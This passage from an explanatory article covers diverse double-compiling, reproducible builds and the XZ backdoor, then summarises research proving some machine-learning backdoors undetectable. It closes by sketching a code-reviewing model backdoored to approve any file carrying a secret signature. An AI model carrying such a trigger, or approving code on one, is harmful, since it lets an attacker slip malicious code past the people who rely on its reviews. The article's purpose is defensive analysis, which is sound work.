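These tests show that the method can work on a large, widely used compiler. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would detect attacks in practice, because only one of the four compilers contained an attack, and Wheeler knew which. Every mismatch with tcc and GCC was a false alarm that took considerable effort to explain. A busy maintainer might dismiss a mismatch caused by a real attack, as people dismissed Valgrind's warnings about XZ.

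Wheeler knows of one later use outside his own work. Developers tested GNU Mes, a compiler used as the starting point for building an entire operating system from source. They compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and always got the same executable. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, since the three GCC versions are closely related and the distributions share many components.

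### Making builds repeatable

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same executable. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time or process files in an unpredictable order. The developers of one Lisp compiler had to sort the results of the language's set functions, which can return items in any order. Debian, Fedora and other projects have been removing such sources of variation from their software.

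Wheeler originally hoped to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora. He and a colleague couldn't recreate it because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was built, so he compiled his own.

Reproducible builds can expose tampering on a single machine, because other people can rebuild the program and compare the results. In 2015, for example, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that it put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. If the builds had been reproducible, rebuilding an app with the genuine software would have revealed a difference.

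If everyone uses the same tampered compiler, their reproducible builds will all produce the same tampered program. Diverse double-compiling addresses that problem. Neither method helps if the attack is in the files that everyone starts from. For example, a reproducible build from XZ's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor too.

Some testers accept a looser match that ignores timestamps and certain extra files. This saves developers work but gives an attacker somewhere to hide code. Wheeler argues that the risk is low if the source code isn't malicious, because it then wouldn't need to run code from those files.

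### A faithful copy of bad source

If the source contains a backdoor or an accidental bug, an untampered second compiler will translate it faithfully and the results will match. A match does make the source worth reviewing, because the executable then contains nothing that isn't in the source.

Reviewers may have to read the source code of more than the latest version. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying attack to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. The version 2 compiler then inserts the attack into the version 3 compiler when it compiles it. If the tester uses version 2's source in the first step, stage 1 will contain the attack and pass it to stage 2. Stage 2 will then match the tampered version 3 compiler, so the test will miss the attack. Wheeler therefore says reviewers must examine both versions' source, and recommends testing every release before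 anyone uses it to compile another.

An attacker can also exploit a bug that a compiler's developers introduced by accident. In 2015, Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr demonstrated this with sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, by writing innocent-looking code that a compiler bug turned into a backdoor. Diverse double-compiling could confirm only that the compiler matched its source, which also contained the bug. Compiling sudo with a second compiler and comparing how the two versions behave might reveal the backdoor, but only if someone tested an input that triggered it.

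### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Machine-learning models have no readable source that explains each decision, so a tester can't compare a model with its source in this way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved two theorems about backdoors, which are hidden changes that let an attacker control a model's answer by preparing the input in a special way.

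The first theorem covers any model but assumes the tester can only run it and see its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a number that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. No feasible search, by fuzzing or otherwise, would find a valid signature. The XZ backdoor relied on a similar check.

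In the second theorem, the tester can see everything about the trained model, including its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The theorem covers only certain training methods that begin by transforming the data with random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient test can distinguish these from ordinary random numbers.

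Both theorems depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. They prove that some backdoors are undetectable if those assumptions hold, but don't establish how many real backdoors are undetectable. The second theorem also doesn't cover the way developers train today's large language models.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues study when defence against backdoors is possible in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their setup, an attacker changes a function's output for one input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that contains a convenient signature.

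With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning a function in that class from examples, since a defender who can learn the original function can check whether the suspect one gives a different answer. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can efficiently work out how.

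These results don't transfer directly to readable source code. Someone who can only run the program can't detect the first theorem's signature check, but a reviewer can see it in the source. The second attack needs a large set of numbers that would look random even in an untampered model, and most source files contain no such numbers. XZ's binary test files were an exception, and the attacker used them. Programmers can obfuscate source code too, but maintainers can reject code they can't follow.

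Readable code can still mislead. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look harmless but do something malicious. Wheeler notes that simple precautions defeat some of these tricks. For instance, reformatting the code before review exposes instructions that an attacker has indented past the edge of the screen.

The first theorem applies more directly to detectors that are machine-learning models. A supplier could give a code-reviewing model a backdoor that made it approve any file containing a valid signature, perhaps disguised as an identifier in a comment. Tests with planted bugs would not reveal the backdoor. A second model might still report a bug in a signed file, but comparing the two models' answers would be much less informative than comparing compilers. Models without backdoors often disagree about the same code, so a disagreement would not show that anyone had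 tampered with either one.
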